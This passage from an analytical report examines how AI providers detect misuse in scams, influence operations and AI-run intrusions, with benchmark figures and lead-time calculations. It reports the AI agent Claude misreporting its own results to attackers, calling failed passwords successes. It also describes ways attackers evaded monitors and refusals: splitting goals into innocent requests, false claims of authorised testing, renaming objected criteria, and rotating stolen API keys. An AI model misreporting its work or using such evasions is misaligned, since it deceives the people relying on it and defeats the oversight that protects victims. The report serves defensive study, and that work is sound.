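Other monitors reassess a conversation as it unfolds. *The Anatomy of Scam Scenarios* (2026) describes a detector that labels each turn as unrelated to a scam, part of the scammer's story, or direct evidence of a scam. It then tracks how much evidence has appeared and how many turns have passed since the first piece. In the study's examples of pig butchering, where a scammer builds a relationship before proposing a fake investment, the first direct evidence came on average at turn 5.3 of 16.6. A detector that relies on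 direct evidence therefore has little evidence to use for the first third of the chat, and real scams of this kind can last for months.

A detector can also keep a running summary as its memory, as in *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (2026). In a test on 110 scams from real sources and 150 other chats, the detector caught 98.2% of the scams and wrongly flagged four of the other chats (2.7%). Working alone, the part that analyzes the whole conversation took 5.1 turns on average to detect a scam, while the part that analyzes single messages took 8.2.

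In this test, 96.4% of the chats the detector flagged were scams, but 42% of all the chats were scams. If only one chat in 1,000 were a scam, the same error rates would mean that about 3.5% of flagged chats were scams. The innocent chats in the test also did not resemble scams, so real courtship would probably set off more false alarms. One of the few scams the detector missed was a pig-butchering exchange that read like a familiar personal conversation and never reached a request for money. Nearly all chats on the studio's apps would have been similar.

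*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tests whether monitors raise the alarm at the right time. The benchmark has about 6,200 synthetic transcripts of AI agents. In one set of 582, a user splits a harmful goal into three to thirteen requests that each look innocent. The researchers marked a "harm window" in each transcript, which runs from the agent's first harmful step to the completion of the goal and typically spans about 10 messages. They compared the monitors at settings that flagged at most 10% of benign transcripts.

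| Monitor | Harmful transcripts flagged at any point | First flag inside the harm window |
|---|---|---|
| Reads only the current message | 78% | 33% |
| Reads the whole conversation | 96% | 17% |
| Reads the whole conversation but judges only the agent's actions | 94% | 43% |
| Extracts suspicious passages, then judges only those | 93% | 50% |

(The two columns can use different settings, since the researchers chose the best one for each measure.)

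Reading the whole conversation clearly helps to detect a harmful goal. The poor timing came almost entirely from flags that were too early. Early flags can give a provider lead time, but when Pramod and colleagues inspected a sample of 21, they often found preparatory steps that had not caused harm, and in one case nothing harmful at all. A provider that bans someone at that stage is acting on a prediction. It could reasonably use the early flag to watch more closely and wait for the harmful step before cutting off access, if that leaves enough time to react.

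These numbers would be much worse on real traffic. In the earlier example with 100 malicious accounts in a million, a 10% false-positive rate would flag more than 1,000 innocent accounts for each malicious one. A single model generated all the transcripts, and other models labelled the message where the harm began. Two of those models picked the same message in only 67.5% of the cases that both labelled.

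### Monitors that add up evidence across accounts

A monitor that reads one conversation at a time cannot detect a task that someone has divided among several accounts. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built one that can. A model first scores each new request for suspicion between 0 and 1. The software groups the request with similar earlier requests from any account and keeps a record of the most suspicious requests in each group. When the sum of a group's highest scores exceeds a threshold, a second model reads those requests together and decides whether they belong to one operation.

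Suppose a provider refuses any request that scores above 0.8, and has a second model review a group of requests when its top five scores add up to more than 2. Five requests in the same group, each from a different account and scoring 0.45, would pass individually, but the second model would review them because their scores total 2.25. Clio also groups conversations by meaning, but this monitor updates its groups as requests arrive, so it can act during an attack. It added almost no delay to about 99% of requests.

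Brown and colleagues tested it on 50 simulated hacking tasks hidden among ordinary coding and web conversations. With 100 benign conversations for each harmful one, it caught 65.8% of the operations while refusing something in 1.47% of the benign conversations. The best monitor without a memory caught 55% at the same false-positive rate. At a more sensitive setting, the monitor with a memory caught 85% but disrupted 4.3% of benign conversations. In the slowest cases at that setting, it needed about 25 harmful steps to detect an operation, while a monitor without a memory needed 37 and caught fewer operations.

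The advantage was larger with only 10 benign conversations per harmful one, and it would presumably shrink further at real base rates. A false-positive rate of 1.47% is also high for a system that refuses requests automatically, since it would interrupt about 400 of 27,200 benign conversations.

This method would probably have done little against the dating apps. It combines weak signals, and most of the personas' messages gave none. Five requests that score 0.05 each add up to 0.25, and the provider's honest companion apps would produce the same total. Clio could have put the personas in one cluster because they shared a prompt, but someone would still have had to find out that the users were being deceived.

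### Two scams with paperwork

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes two frauds, both very likely based in Cambodia, that left much plainer evidence than the dating apps did. OpenAI divides such scams into the "ping" that makes contact, the "zing" that stirs up emotion and the "sting" that takes the money. The dating apps carried out the sting in the coin shop, outside the chats. The scammers behind the other two frauds used ChatGPT in all three stages, often for translation.

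Operation "Date Bait" advertised a fake dating agency to young men in Indonesia. An AI chatbot posed as a flirtatious receptionist and sent them to Telegram, where staff using ChatGPT continued the chat alongside automated messages. A "mentor" then pressed each target to complete a series of "missions" that required payment, such as a hotel deposit, and finally demanded one large invented fee. The staff had ChatGPT write daily reports that listed each victim, the employees assigned to them and a "kill" value, the amount they hoped to take at the end. In isolated cases, users who asked for tax advice gave their occupation as "scammer".

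Operation "False Witness" targeted people who had already lost money to fraud. Its operators invented at least six law firms, impersonated real lawyers and the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, and promised to recover the losses in return for advance fees. Most of their requests to ChatGPT were for translations, including replies in the style of a lawyer, which a real law firm might also want. They also asked for a fake New York bar membership card, which a real firm would be less likely to want, and ChatGPT produced one.

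The network's paperwork revealed more than its romantic messages did, and similar paperwork appears in a later case. In August, Schneier on Security's *LLM-Based Social Engineering Scams* (2026) discussed another Cambodian network, which used dating personas to introduce fake investments in cryptocurrency and gold. OpenAI found that some users in the network had ChatGPT draft staff announcements and documents that appeared to concern recruitment, immigration status and employee discipline. A monitor that reads all of an account's activity would have a good chance of connecting such documents to the romantic messages, whereas a fraud classifier might not flag a disciplinary notice.

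Those documents are also a reminder that the person using an account may be a captive. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 115 low-level workers from scam compounds, most of whom were survivors of human trafficking. A provider that reports such a worker to the police for fraud may be reporting a trafficking victim.

### Where the trails began, and how late

Anthropic does not say what started its investigation of GTG-15001, although it mentions an internal investigation or a tip for many other cases in the same report. Most of the evidence it describes came from its logs. Anthropic also says that its general checks for account abuse often catch accounts linked to Chinese relays, so it may have banned some of the studio's accounts without knowing about the dating apps.

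OpenAI does not say how it first noticed "Date Bait" either. Its main evidence is what the scammers typed, which suggested that they were targeting hundreds of people at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI could not verify those figures, and scammers may exaggerate to their bosses.

People outside OpenAI had noticed the scam in "False Witness". The FBI and at least one of the impersonated law firms issued public warnings, and the FBI notice that OpenAI cites dates from August 2025, six months before OpenAI's report. OpenAI does not say whether a warning prompted its investigation. Another company can also have some of the evidence. When OpenAI (2025) banned a group of accounts for an earlier romance and investment scam, Meta had recently identified related activity on its own platform, apparently from a new scam compound in Cambodia.

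In all three main cases the scammers had already contacted victims, so none has a positive lead time. GTG-15001's personas were active for at least the two weeks that Anthropic measured. If users were buying coins from the start of those two weeks, the lead time was minus two weeks at best, and probably much worse, since the studio is unlikely to have assembled 20 apps and 4,700 personas just beforehand. For "False Witness", the lead time was about minus six months or worse if OpenAI banned the accounts shortly before its report. "Date Bait" has no dates from which to estimate a lead time, but OpenAI thinks it was likely defrauding hundreds of people a month.

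The best time to stop the dating apps before they did harm was probably while the studio was still building them. Requests to program a swipe feed or a coin shop would not have been enough to identify the fraud, because honest developers make them all the time. The plans to mislead app-store reviewers were much more suspicious. If the studio worked on those plans with Claude before the first app opened, Anthropic already had evidence of fraud in its logs by then.

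## Influence operations: what investigators at OpenAI and Anthropic found

The operators of a Russian propaganda campaign in Latin America used ChatGPT for paperwork, much as the "Date Bait" scammers had it write up each day's victims for their bosses. The campaign was an influence operation, an attempt to sway opinion or politics while hiding who is responsible. OpenAI banned the operators' accounts and described the campaign on October 8, 2026, in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. It called the campaign "Dark Clark", after a fake persona named Mia Clark. The report also describes an Iranian operation, which OpenAI called "Bogus Bylines".

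### A campaign described in its own staff reports

Dark Clark's operators mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to an unknown superior. In most cases, OpenAI did not see them use its models to create campaign material, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). OpenAI's investigators were therefore reading about a campaign whose content mostly came from elsewhere.

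Some of that content came from people who did not know they were taking part. The operators appear to have used the Mia Clark persona to control the Social Research Center, which presented itself as a research platform on the Indian diaspora in Latin America. Antoniuk (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that they hired local people to do research for the centre, apparently without mentioning Russia. These employees seem to have written much of what the centre published. Their work was real research, so a classifier would have had little chance of recognising it as part of a covert operation.

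The campaign mostly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation, though some of it seemed meant to influence politics in Argentina and Bolivia. The operators used ChatGPT for some of the deception, including fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Lautman (2026) reports in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin's Network* that they also impersonated government officials and tricked schools into holding events that could serve as anti-Ukrainian propaganda.

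An internal report in the logs is very useful to investigators. It may cover the whole campaign, including work by hired staff or other companies' models, which investigators couldn't learn about from a batch of generated tweets. Like the scammers' paperwork, it may also be easier to recognise, because the staff may state plainly in it what they have been doing.

However, a report usually comes too late to prevent what it describes, and the people who write it want to impress their bosses. Dark Clark's operators wrote that news outlets had picked up their false stories. OpenAI found some independent support for their claims of success, since some of the stories had spread widely enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials.

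The operators of Bogus Bylines used ChatGPT closer to publication. They invented seven journalists and pitched articles about the US-Iran conflict to small and medium-sized publications. They used ChatGPT to improve the drafts and to help with the pitches and internal reports. OpenAI found nearly 100 articles under the false names in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers. The network became more active after the US-Iran war began in 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). The network also generated batches of comments in English and Persian, but few people liked or answered them.

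An editor who received just one of these pitches would have seen a competent article by an unfamiliar freelancer, and would have had little chance of noticing that the byline was deceptive. An advantage of searching logs is that OpenAI could see the same people, prompting in Persian through VPNs (services that disguise a user's location), preparing work for several supposedly unrelated writers.

### From one account to public posts

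Investigators often find related accounts through shared payment cards or internet connections, but the accounts in an influence operation may share neither. In February 2026, OpenAI described such a network, which posted in defence of Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina. OpenAI thought parts of the network were very likely in Pakistan, Armenia and Uruguay. The user in Pakistan wrote prompts in English and the others wrote mostly in Russian, so an investigator going by language and location would have taken them for unrelated customers.

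Investigators identified the operation from the accounts' content and instructions. The accounts produced articles and comments that appeared on the same Facebook pages. These pages posed as Argentinian news outlets, but Facebook's transparency settings listed managers in Uruguay, Armenia and Pakistan. One Russian-speaking user also had ChatGPT translate instructions, apparently for a colleague in Pakistan, on how many posts to publish each day and how to make the fake accounts convincing.

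Investigators can also use websites to link the parts of an operation. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites to one Claude account run by LKM Company, a French advertising agency. The domains were registered from France within ten weeks in mid-2025, and all were on shared hosting. In the usage logs, the prompts specified the same data format, exact character limits and three or four internal links per article. To readers, the sites would have looked like local newsrooms with opposing politics, because the agency often rewrote the same story with opposite ideological slants for different audiences.

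The most convincing step is to find the generated text in public. In an operation OpenAI called "Fish Food", a user linked to the Russian propaganda network Rybar generated seven tweets with one prompt. OpenAI found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. It also found matching comments on Telegram channels with no declared connection to Rybar.

A rough calculation shows why an exact match is such strong evidence. Let p be the average chance that a writer on a given subject picks a particular next word, w the number of words in the comment and N the number of public posts on the subject. The expected number of matches by coincidence is

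N × p^w

Suppose there are a billion posts and p, the chance of each word matching, is one in four. A 20-word comment would match by coincidence about 0.001 times, so one match is enough to show a connection. A five-word comment would match nearly a million times, so finding "My electricity bill has doubled!" on X doesn't show a connection. Language models are more predictable than people, which raises p and makes chance matches of long comments less rare. Checking a batch makes up for this, because several long comments from one prompt would all have to match by chance.

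Investigators also need to know whether a post appeared online before or after a user pasted it into ChatGPT. If it was already online, the user may only have wanted a translation. In the Rudnev case, a Russian-speaking user edited an article on October 26, 2025, and it appeared online the next day under a Spanish-sounding byline. That order is hard to explain unless the user had some connection to the publication.

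Small edits to ChatGPT's output do not necessarily prevent investigators from matching it to a published article. A user in another Russian operation, which OpenAI called "No Bell", sometimes told ChatGPT to avoid long dashes because readers associate them with AI. OpenAI found one of the user's articles on a Ghanaian news site with the dashes removed and a sentence garbled where one had been. Many such articles carried the byline "Dr Manuel Godsin", supposedly a graduate of the University of Bergen. OpenAI did not find the name in the university's library or Norway's national research database.

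An exact match between a posted comment and ChatGPT's output connects the comment to the prompt, but investigators need other evidence to show that the poster belonged to the operation. OpenAI could not confirm how the Fish Food comments reached the accounts that posted them. Some of those accounts also posted material that ChatGPT had not written, and a real supporter could have copied a comment from a shared document.

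When most of the content comes from elsewhere, as in Dark Clark, investigators may have no generated text to match, but they can look for details that the operators mention. A Chinese user's status report from October 2025 included a newly launched Japanese hashtag meaning "right-wing symbiont", which OpenAI found used a small number of times on X, Blogspot and the art site Pixiv. The same user mentioned a website called the "pro-Japan exhibition hall", a name that matched the logo of a site OpenAI had exposed in 2024.

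These matches are weaker because anyone can describe something they have seen online. The obscure hashtag is fairly good evidence, since hardly anyone outside the operation would have known about it. The user also described a fake obituary for the dissident Jie Lijian, but Voice of America had reported on that hoax in 2023, so someone with no part in it could have read the story and claimed credit.

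### How far an operation spreads

OpenAI and Anthropic both rate influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo published through the Brookings Institution in 2020, before he joined OpenAI. The scale has six categories, based on where the content spreads.

| Category | How far the content has spread | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform | "Tech and Tariffs" |
| 2 | Several communities on one platform, or one community on several | The French agency's fake news sites |
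| 3 | Several communities on several platforms | Fish Food |
| 4 | Mainstream media | The Rudnev network, No Bell |
| 5 | Celebrities or other prominent people amplify it | Dark Clark |
| 6 | It provokes a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence | None of the cases here |

("Tech and Tariffs" was a set of Chinese accounts that made comments and cartoons about American technology policy, described in OpenAI's *"Tech and Tariffs" Campaign* (2026).)

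Dark Clark was the first Category 5 operation that OpenAI disrupted. An operation cannot reach that category until other people have spread its claims, so its lead time will almost certainly be negative. The operators wrote that they had used a fake email address for a regional education authority in May 2026. If that was the first harm and OpenAI banned the accounts shortly before its report, the lead time was about minus five months, though the harm may well have started earlier. For Bogus Bylines, the first known article dates from July 2025 and the latest from October 2026, so the same assumption gives a lead time of about minus 15 months.

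A low rating is much less informative about lead time. It could mean that the provider stopped an operation early or that few people were interested in its posts. Anthropic says it disrupted the French agency's network "early, before it could build an authentic audience". By then the network had published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, an average of about 127 per site. The domains dated from mid-2025, and Anthropic's report covers disruptions from December 2025 onwards, so the agency probably had months to find readers. Poor demand for the articles would therefore explain the lack of an authentic audience as well as early disruption would.

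The categories also do not measure how many people saw something or believed it. OpenAI put the Rudnev network at the low end of Category 4 because regional news sites carried some of its articles, although its Facebook posts typically drew fewer than ten reactions. It put Fish Food in Category 3, although that operation probably reached far more people, since Rybar's main Telegram channel had about 1.4 million subscribers. Of the six matching tweets in Fish Food, the most popular had over 150,000 views and came from an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least popular had 57 views and came from an account with 827. Audience size therefore probably mattered much more than the quality of the writing.

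Ratings can also change with better evidence. OpenAI had put a Russian operation called "Stop News" in Category 3, partly because it appeared to have partnerships with other organisations. OpenAI revisited that rating in 2025 after VIGINUM, the French agency that tracks foreign interference, and independent researchers showed that the partnerships were probably fictional. The operators had exaggerated in public as well as to their bosses, and outsiders found the error because they could check the public claims.

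### Three other cases

The Chinese user with the hashtag had an account linked to a person associated with Chinese law enforcement. In mid-October 2025, the user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. The plan included fake emails from foreign residents and fake social media accounts complaining about the cost of living. ChatGPT refused, but at the end of the month the user returned with a status report on what was clearly the same campaign and asked ChatGPT to polish the report.

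The refused request was as good an early warning as a provider is likely to get. In it, the user named the target and the methods, up to two weeks before the first posts that OpenAI found. But the user still had access to the account at the end of October, so OpenAI had not banned it soon after the refusal. A ban would not have stopped the campaign, because the operators went ahead without ChatGPT. In reports, the user mentioned Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Qwen running on the operators' own machines, where OpenAI has no logs.

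A faster investigation might still have been useful for warning social media companies to watch for the accounts. According to the user, platforms took down almost 200 of them within days. None of the posts that OpenAI found drew much attention. The most popular image on Pixiv had 108 views, and no video on one of the YouTube channels had more than four views.

OpenAI learned a lot because the user came back, whether or not it left the account open deliberately. The reports described "cyber special operations" with hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and over 100 tactics for harassing critics. An immediate ban would have cut off this source of information without preventing the Takaichi campaign. The decision whether to ban the account would have been harder if the user had needed ChatGPT to carry out the plan.

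The second case, from June 2026, involved accounts that wrote about the effect of AI data centres on American electricity bills. According to OpenAI's *"Data Center Bandwagon" Campaign* (2026), the operators probably worked on social media for a private Chinese company with provincial governments as clients. They used Chinese prompts to request English comments written as if by Americans from various backgrounds. The comments appeared on X beside links to real news stories about power prices. The operators also uploaded a report on how to build convincing Facebook accounts and keep them active. OpenAI does not say what first drew its attention. Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026) noted that the campaign does not seem to have worked.

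In the third case, which Anthropic calls GTG-04001, a Russian speaker in the Central African Republic used Claude to run daily propaganda through Radio Lengo Songo. Claude wrote scripts, as well as staff contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia. It also scored employees' articles to help decide whom to fire. When Claude objected to the political criteria in the scoring, the user gave them neutral names and continued. Claude also refused to name real people as militants. Naming them could have led the security forces to act against them. The user attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead.

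Anthropic learned of this network from All Eyes on Wagner, a group that investigates Russia's Wagner mercenaries and their successors. The group also independently confirmed who was involved. Anthropic rated the operation Category 4 because the station broadcast its content every day and local news outlets carried it. According to All Eyes on Wagner, the Wagner Group created and funded the station in 2017, years before Claude existed, so Anthropic could not have stopped the operation before it started.

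| Case | First known signal | Reach when disrupted | Sign of return or survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Cyber special operations" | A plan that ChatGPT refused to help with | Very little in the posts OpenAI found | Went ahead without ChatGPT, with apparent links to a network that Meta reported on in 2023 |
| "Data Center Bandwagon" | Not disclosed | Apparently ineffective | Plans for backup social media accounts |
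| GTG-04001 | A tip from outside researchers | Category 4, on daily radio | No return reported |

Anthropic linked GTG-04001 to Politology, an organisation that grew out of the Wagner Group's propaganda work and is now reportedly under Russia's foreign intelligence service. OpenAI found signs that Dark Clark was connected to the same organisation. If both companies are right, Politology was using two American companies' models on two continents, and neither company could see in its own logs how Politology was using the other's models.

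Other operators have moved between providers after a ban. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), OpenAI linked an actor it had banned the year before to an operation Anthropic had exposed, which it could do because Anthropic had published enough detail. Stop News also returned to OpenAI's models a year after the company first reported on it. The bans still hindered the operators, since new accounts take time and money. But a report that an operation has ended usually means only that particular accounts have lost access to one company's models.

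### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can often check the public material in an influence operation. In August 2026, OpenAI banned Russian accounts that were promoting the International Burke Institute, a supposed expert community in Israel. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) found that 34 of 36 articles sampled from the institute's website were copies of other people's work. A former director of the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations that the institute listed at least three of the Council's current and former experts, none of whom had heard of it. The website existed in February 2025, but Fortune (2026) searched archived versions and found nothing published there before October 2025.

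The institute maintained that it was a legitimate think tank and argued that it could not be held responsible for third parties citing its work. The objection is fair in principle, because a Russian account can promote an institute that has no connection to Russia. The copied articles and unwitting experts show that the institute misrepresented itself, but not who ran it. The evidence connecting the Russian accounts to its promotion is in logs that only OpenAI can read.

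OpenAI did not name the outlets that published the Bogus Bylines articles, so nobody else can easily count the articles or ask the editors what happened. It did give the exact hashtag in the Takaichi case and the Godsin byline in No Bell, so other researchers can search for both.

Companies have some good reasons to withhold details of their investigations. Operators could use them to avoid detection, which is why Anthropic keeps some of Clio's settings secret. The Data Center Bandwagon team had already studied Facebook's enforcement closely and planned to separate its accounts' activity to hide their coordination, so a published list of warning signs would have helped it. Companies also need to protect privacy, so OpenAI redacts details in its screenshots and blurs comments from unrelated users. These reasons justify keeping raw logs from the public, but a company could still let a few trusted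 researchers compare its conclusions with a sample of the logs.

A larger problem is that companies choose which operations to describe. Anthropic says the cases in its September report "aren’t typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found. OpenAI wrote in its *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) that it publishes to help others "identify and disrupt" foreign manipulation. Both approaches favour interesting cases, so the share of Russian or Category 4 operations in these reports is not a reliable estimate of their share in the world. Readers also cannot tell how many operations went unnoticed.

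Two companies could estimate that number with a method that biologists use to count fish. Suppose OpenAI finds 20 operations in a year that use both ChatGPT and Facebook, Meta finds 15, and five are on both lists. If the companies searched independently, OpenAI found about a third of the operations on Meta's list, so it probably found about a third of all of them:

total ≈ 20 × 15 ÷ 5 = 60

Together they found 30, so they missed about 30 more. The estimate depends heavily on the two companies finding operations independently. OpenAI began investigating No Bell after a lead from Meta, and every such lead increases the overlap between their lists. If ten operations were on both lists, the formula would give a total of 30, and the companies would seem to have missed only five. To get a useful number, they would have to publish full lists and note who found each operation first.

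Even then, the estimate would leave out operators who avoid American models. The Executive Brief's *OpenAI says China-linked accounts stoked US data-centre backlash over electricity prices* quoted the disinformation researcher Darren Linvill, who called China's work with AI "interesting but not effective" and doubted that a serious effort would use OpenAI's services. If he is right, the published cases overrepresent careless or minor operators. Dark Clark is some evidence against this view, since its operators used ChatGPT and still reached Category 5. But they made most of their content elsewhere, and OpenAI might have known nothing about the campaign if they had written their reports themselves instead of using ChatGPT.

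### Real people with the same opinions

Data Center Bandwagon joined an argument that Americans were already having. In 2025, local opposition blocked or delayed dozens of data centre projects worth more than $150 billion, according to figures from the research project Data Center Watch reported by The Next Web (2026). Many of these opponents presumably also use ChatGPT to write comments about their electricity bills. A classifier trained on the operation's comments would flag theirs too, because the opinions and even the news links are the same. Anthropic had a milder version of this problem in 2024, when its search for election misuse also picked up many ordinary political questions.

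Looking at behaviour instead of opinions helps, but some innocent users behave like the operators. Suppose 100,000 accounts ask for comments about data centres in a month, and 20 of them belong to an operation. If 1% of the innocent users write prompts in a foreign language and connect through a VPN, about 1,000 of them match the pattern. A rule that flagged every match would catch all 20 of the operation's accounts, but they would make up only about 2% of the accounts flagged.

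Those 1,000 people would include immigrants who are more comfortable in their first language. In the Chinese cases, some could also be critics of the Chinese government, who have good reason to hide their location. Operators in both Chinese cases tried to harass "Teacher Li", a dissident who runs a popular X account about China. A supporter who used ChatGPT to translate comments for that account might look quite like the harassers in the metadata, and banning the supporter for that resemblance would partly achieve what the harassers wanted.

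A better signal is a request for many comments in the voices of different people. If only ten of the 1,000 innocent users made such requests, precision would rise to about 67%. Matching the comments to posts from several supposedly unrelated X accounts would raise it further. Each step requires investigators to read more political conversations or search for more people's public posts, so a company that wants to avoid wrongful bans has to surveil suspected accounts more.

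Reports of foreign influence campaigns can harm genuine opponents of data centres even if nobody bans them. Nickel, Khorram and Wendler (2026), in *OpenAI says China launched influence campaign to shape US attitudes*, expected the June findings to fuel claims by Republicans and supporters of AI that foreigners were meddling in the data centre debate. An article from AEI, a free-market think tank, soon described China as an "extraordinarily influential force" in that debate, although the campaign had apparently failed to influence anyone. OpenAI also needs data centres, so it benefits when people associate opposition to them with Beijing. That stake is a good reason to report an operation's small reach as prominently as its origin, though it does not make the evidence false.

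## AI-run computer intrusions and the race between detection and damage

Computer intrusions give a provider much less time to investigate than influence operations do. Propaganda usually takes weeks or months to find an audience, if it finds one at all, so a provider may lose little by investigating for a week. In some of the 2026 cases Anthropic has described, attackers using Claude went from first access to bulk theft within hours. Claude also ran many of the commands inside victims' networks, so the requests in Anthropic's logs were often part of the break-in itself rather than preparation for it.

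### Four campaigns and their missing dates

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes GTG-2002, a criminal who used the coding agent Claude Code to steal data from healthcare, government and other organisations and threaten to publish it. Claude read the stolen financial records to work out how much to demand, then wrote the ransom notes. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes GTG-1002, a group of spies that Anthropic believes worked for the Chinese state. According to that report, Claude did 80% to 90% of the group's tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

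The other two cases come from the September 2026 report. GTG-20006, which Anthropic links to Russian intelligence, spied on Ukrainian and European governments and on drone manufacturers. GTG-50014 covers several criminals suspected of working with ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding payment.

| Campaign | First known activity | Detection | Cut-off | Targets | Harm already done |
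|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-2002 | No date given | June 2025 | No date given, but before the August 2025 report | At least 17 organisations in about a month | Theft of medical, financial and government records, with ransom demands from $75,000 to over $500,000 |
| GTG-1002 | No date given | Mid-September 2025 | Over the next ten days | About 30 | A handful of confirmed breaches |
| GTG-20006 | No date given | No date given | Between December 2025 and August 2026 | More than 20 organisations | Hundreds of gigabytes of data, including email from at least eight organisations and over 300,000 national identity records |
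| GTG-50014 | No date given | No date given | Between December 2025 and August 2026 | No total given | Over a terabyte from one company, plus data on thousands of another company's customer organisations |

All four groups had stolen data before they lost access, so every lead time was negative. People outside Anthropic can estimate the lead time only for GTG-2002. It was about minus one month if the group's month of attacks ended with its discovery in June. Outsiders can't tell whether the attackers in the 2026 cases had been using Claude for days or for half a year.

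The harm is also hard to measure from logs alone. Claude often exaggerated its success to GTG-1002's operators, reporting passwords that did not work or presenting public information as a discovery. Investigators therefore need to check an AI agent's account of its own attack against other evidence.

### Attackers who said they were testers

Many companies pay security testers to attack their systems, and a tester's requests to a model can look the same as a criminal's. GTG-2002 gave Claude standing instructions in a file, which falsely described the work as authorised testing for clients. GTG-1002's operators claimed to work for security firms and divided each attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own. A stricter classifier for single requests would therefore have flagged real testers too.

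Anthropic says the "sustained nature" of GTG-1002's attack eventually triggered detection. At its peak, Claude was making thousands of requests, often several per second. (Anthropic first wrote "thousands of requests per second" and corrected the figure the next day.)

Anthropic apparently found GTG-2002 through ad hoc threat hunting, in which analysts search for suspicious activity on their own initiative. The same method uncovered a Chinese campaign against Vietnamese telecommunications companies and government databases, but by then the attackers had used Claude for nine months. Analysts can recognise patterns that no classifier was built to detect, but they can't search everything, and how soon they look in the right place depends partly on luck.

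Some attackers also hide behind other customers. Members of GTG-50014 broke into organisations and stole their API keys, the secret codes that let a company's software use a model. They then used one stolen key for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. In the logs, these attacks appeared to come from the key's rightful owner.

Anomaly detection should work better than usual against stolen keys. A shop's customer-service software sends similar requests all day, so network attacks made with its key would stand out. This is closer to the closed world in which Sommer and Paxson thought the method could succeed. But a French-speaking activist whom Anthropic calls GTG-50029 built a tool that blended attacks into the owners' normal traffic by rotating among many stolen keys. Blocking a stolen key can shut down the owner's service, so a provider has good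 reason to contact the owner first, even though that takes time.

### Lead time for one victim and for a whole campaign

One member of GTG-50014 went from first access to bulk theft at a software company within hours. In another breach, an attacker used one stolen login token to take full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In Anthropic's examples from GTG-1002, Claude spent one to four hours breaking in and two to six hours extracting a database, while the human operators spent at most half an hour on both. A review that takes two days would be too late to protect such victims, but it may protect later ones.

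It therefore helps to calculate lead time separately for each victim. If the provider cuts off access at time c, and the attackers first harm victim i at time hᵢ, then

lead time for victim i = hᵢ − c

The campaign's lead time is the figure for whichever victim the attackers harm first, so it is always the worst of them.

Suppose an attacker breaks into 17 organisations at even intervals over 30 days and steals each one's data five hours after starting that break-in. The provider's software flags the first attack as soon as it begins, and the provider cuts off the attacker's access when a reviewer confirms the flag.

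| Time until cut-off | Organisations robbed | Organisations spared | Lead time for the campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0 | 17 | plus 4 hours |
| 3 days | 2 | 15 | minus 2.8 days |
| 10 days | 6 | 11 | minus 9.8 days |

The three-day review fails when measured by the campaign's lead time, but it spares 15 of the 17 organisations, the last of which has a lead time of +27 days. A provider that reports only the campaign's lead time understates the benefit of its review, and one that reports only the last organisation's lead time leaves out the two victims the review was too slow to protect.

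A slow review is much less useful when attacks come close together. GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal, attacked about 30 AI companies in about four days, or about one every three hours. If the attacks were evenly spaced, a ban after a three-day review would have come too late to stop about three quarters of them. Even more would have succeeded if the ban didn't hold, and an attacker with a supply of stolen keys may be back within an hour.

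A single breach can also produce many victims. Members of GTG-50014 broke into a software supplier and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. They then copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, covering over 40 companies, in about 34 hours. A stolen token does little damage until somebody uses it, so the first effective action for these companies is a warning from the provider rather than a ban on the attackers. If the provider can identify and warn them quickly, and they cancel the tokens, their lead time may still be positive.

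Warnings also matter because a ban doesn't remove an intruder from a network. Anthropic found evidence that GTG-1002 had handed its access to other teams after the initial break-ins, and those teams may not have needed Claude. The company notified affected organisations while it was still identifying accounts.

A provider may have more time when attackers only want help with preparation, though not always. Using Clio, Anthropic's staff found a Russian-speaking malware developer whose programs appeared on VirusTotal, a public service for checking suspicious files, within two hours of Claude writing the code. The developer may have uploaded them to test whether antivirus software would catch them, or someone else may already have found them on a computer. By contrast, the Chinese-speaking group GTG-10007 ran a long search for unknown flaws in security products and tested its attacks on lab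 copies. A provider that notices this kind of research early could warn the manufacturer before anyone exploits the flaw.

When a breach takes three hours, only an automatic response is likely to be fast enough to protect the first victim. Anthropic now automatically blocks some requests to its most capable models, including requests for help with mass data theft, though false positives interrupt honest users' work. Anthropic says it found no malicious hacking on its Fable and Mythos models, which have the strongest safeguards. The safeguards may well be working, but attackers may also have chosen older models because they refused less, or used Fable or Mythos without being detected.

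### What 832 banned accounts can show

Most of what outsiders know about AI-assisted hacking comes from individual cases. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) gives a broader picture, based on 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards caught some of the accounts, and investigators found others. The researchers left out banned accounts when they had too little detail about what the user had done.

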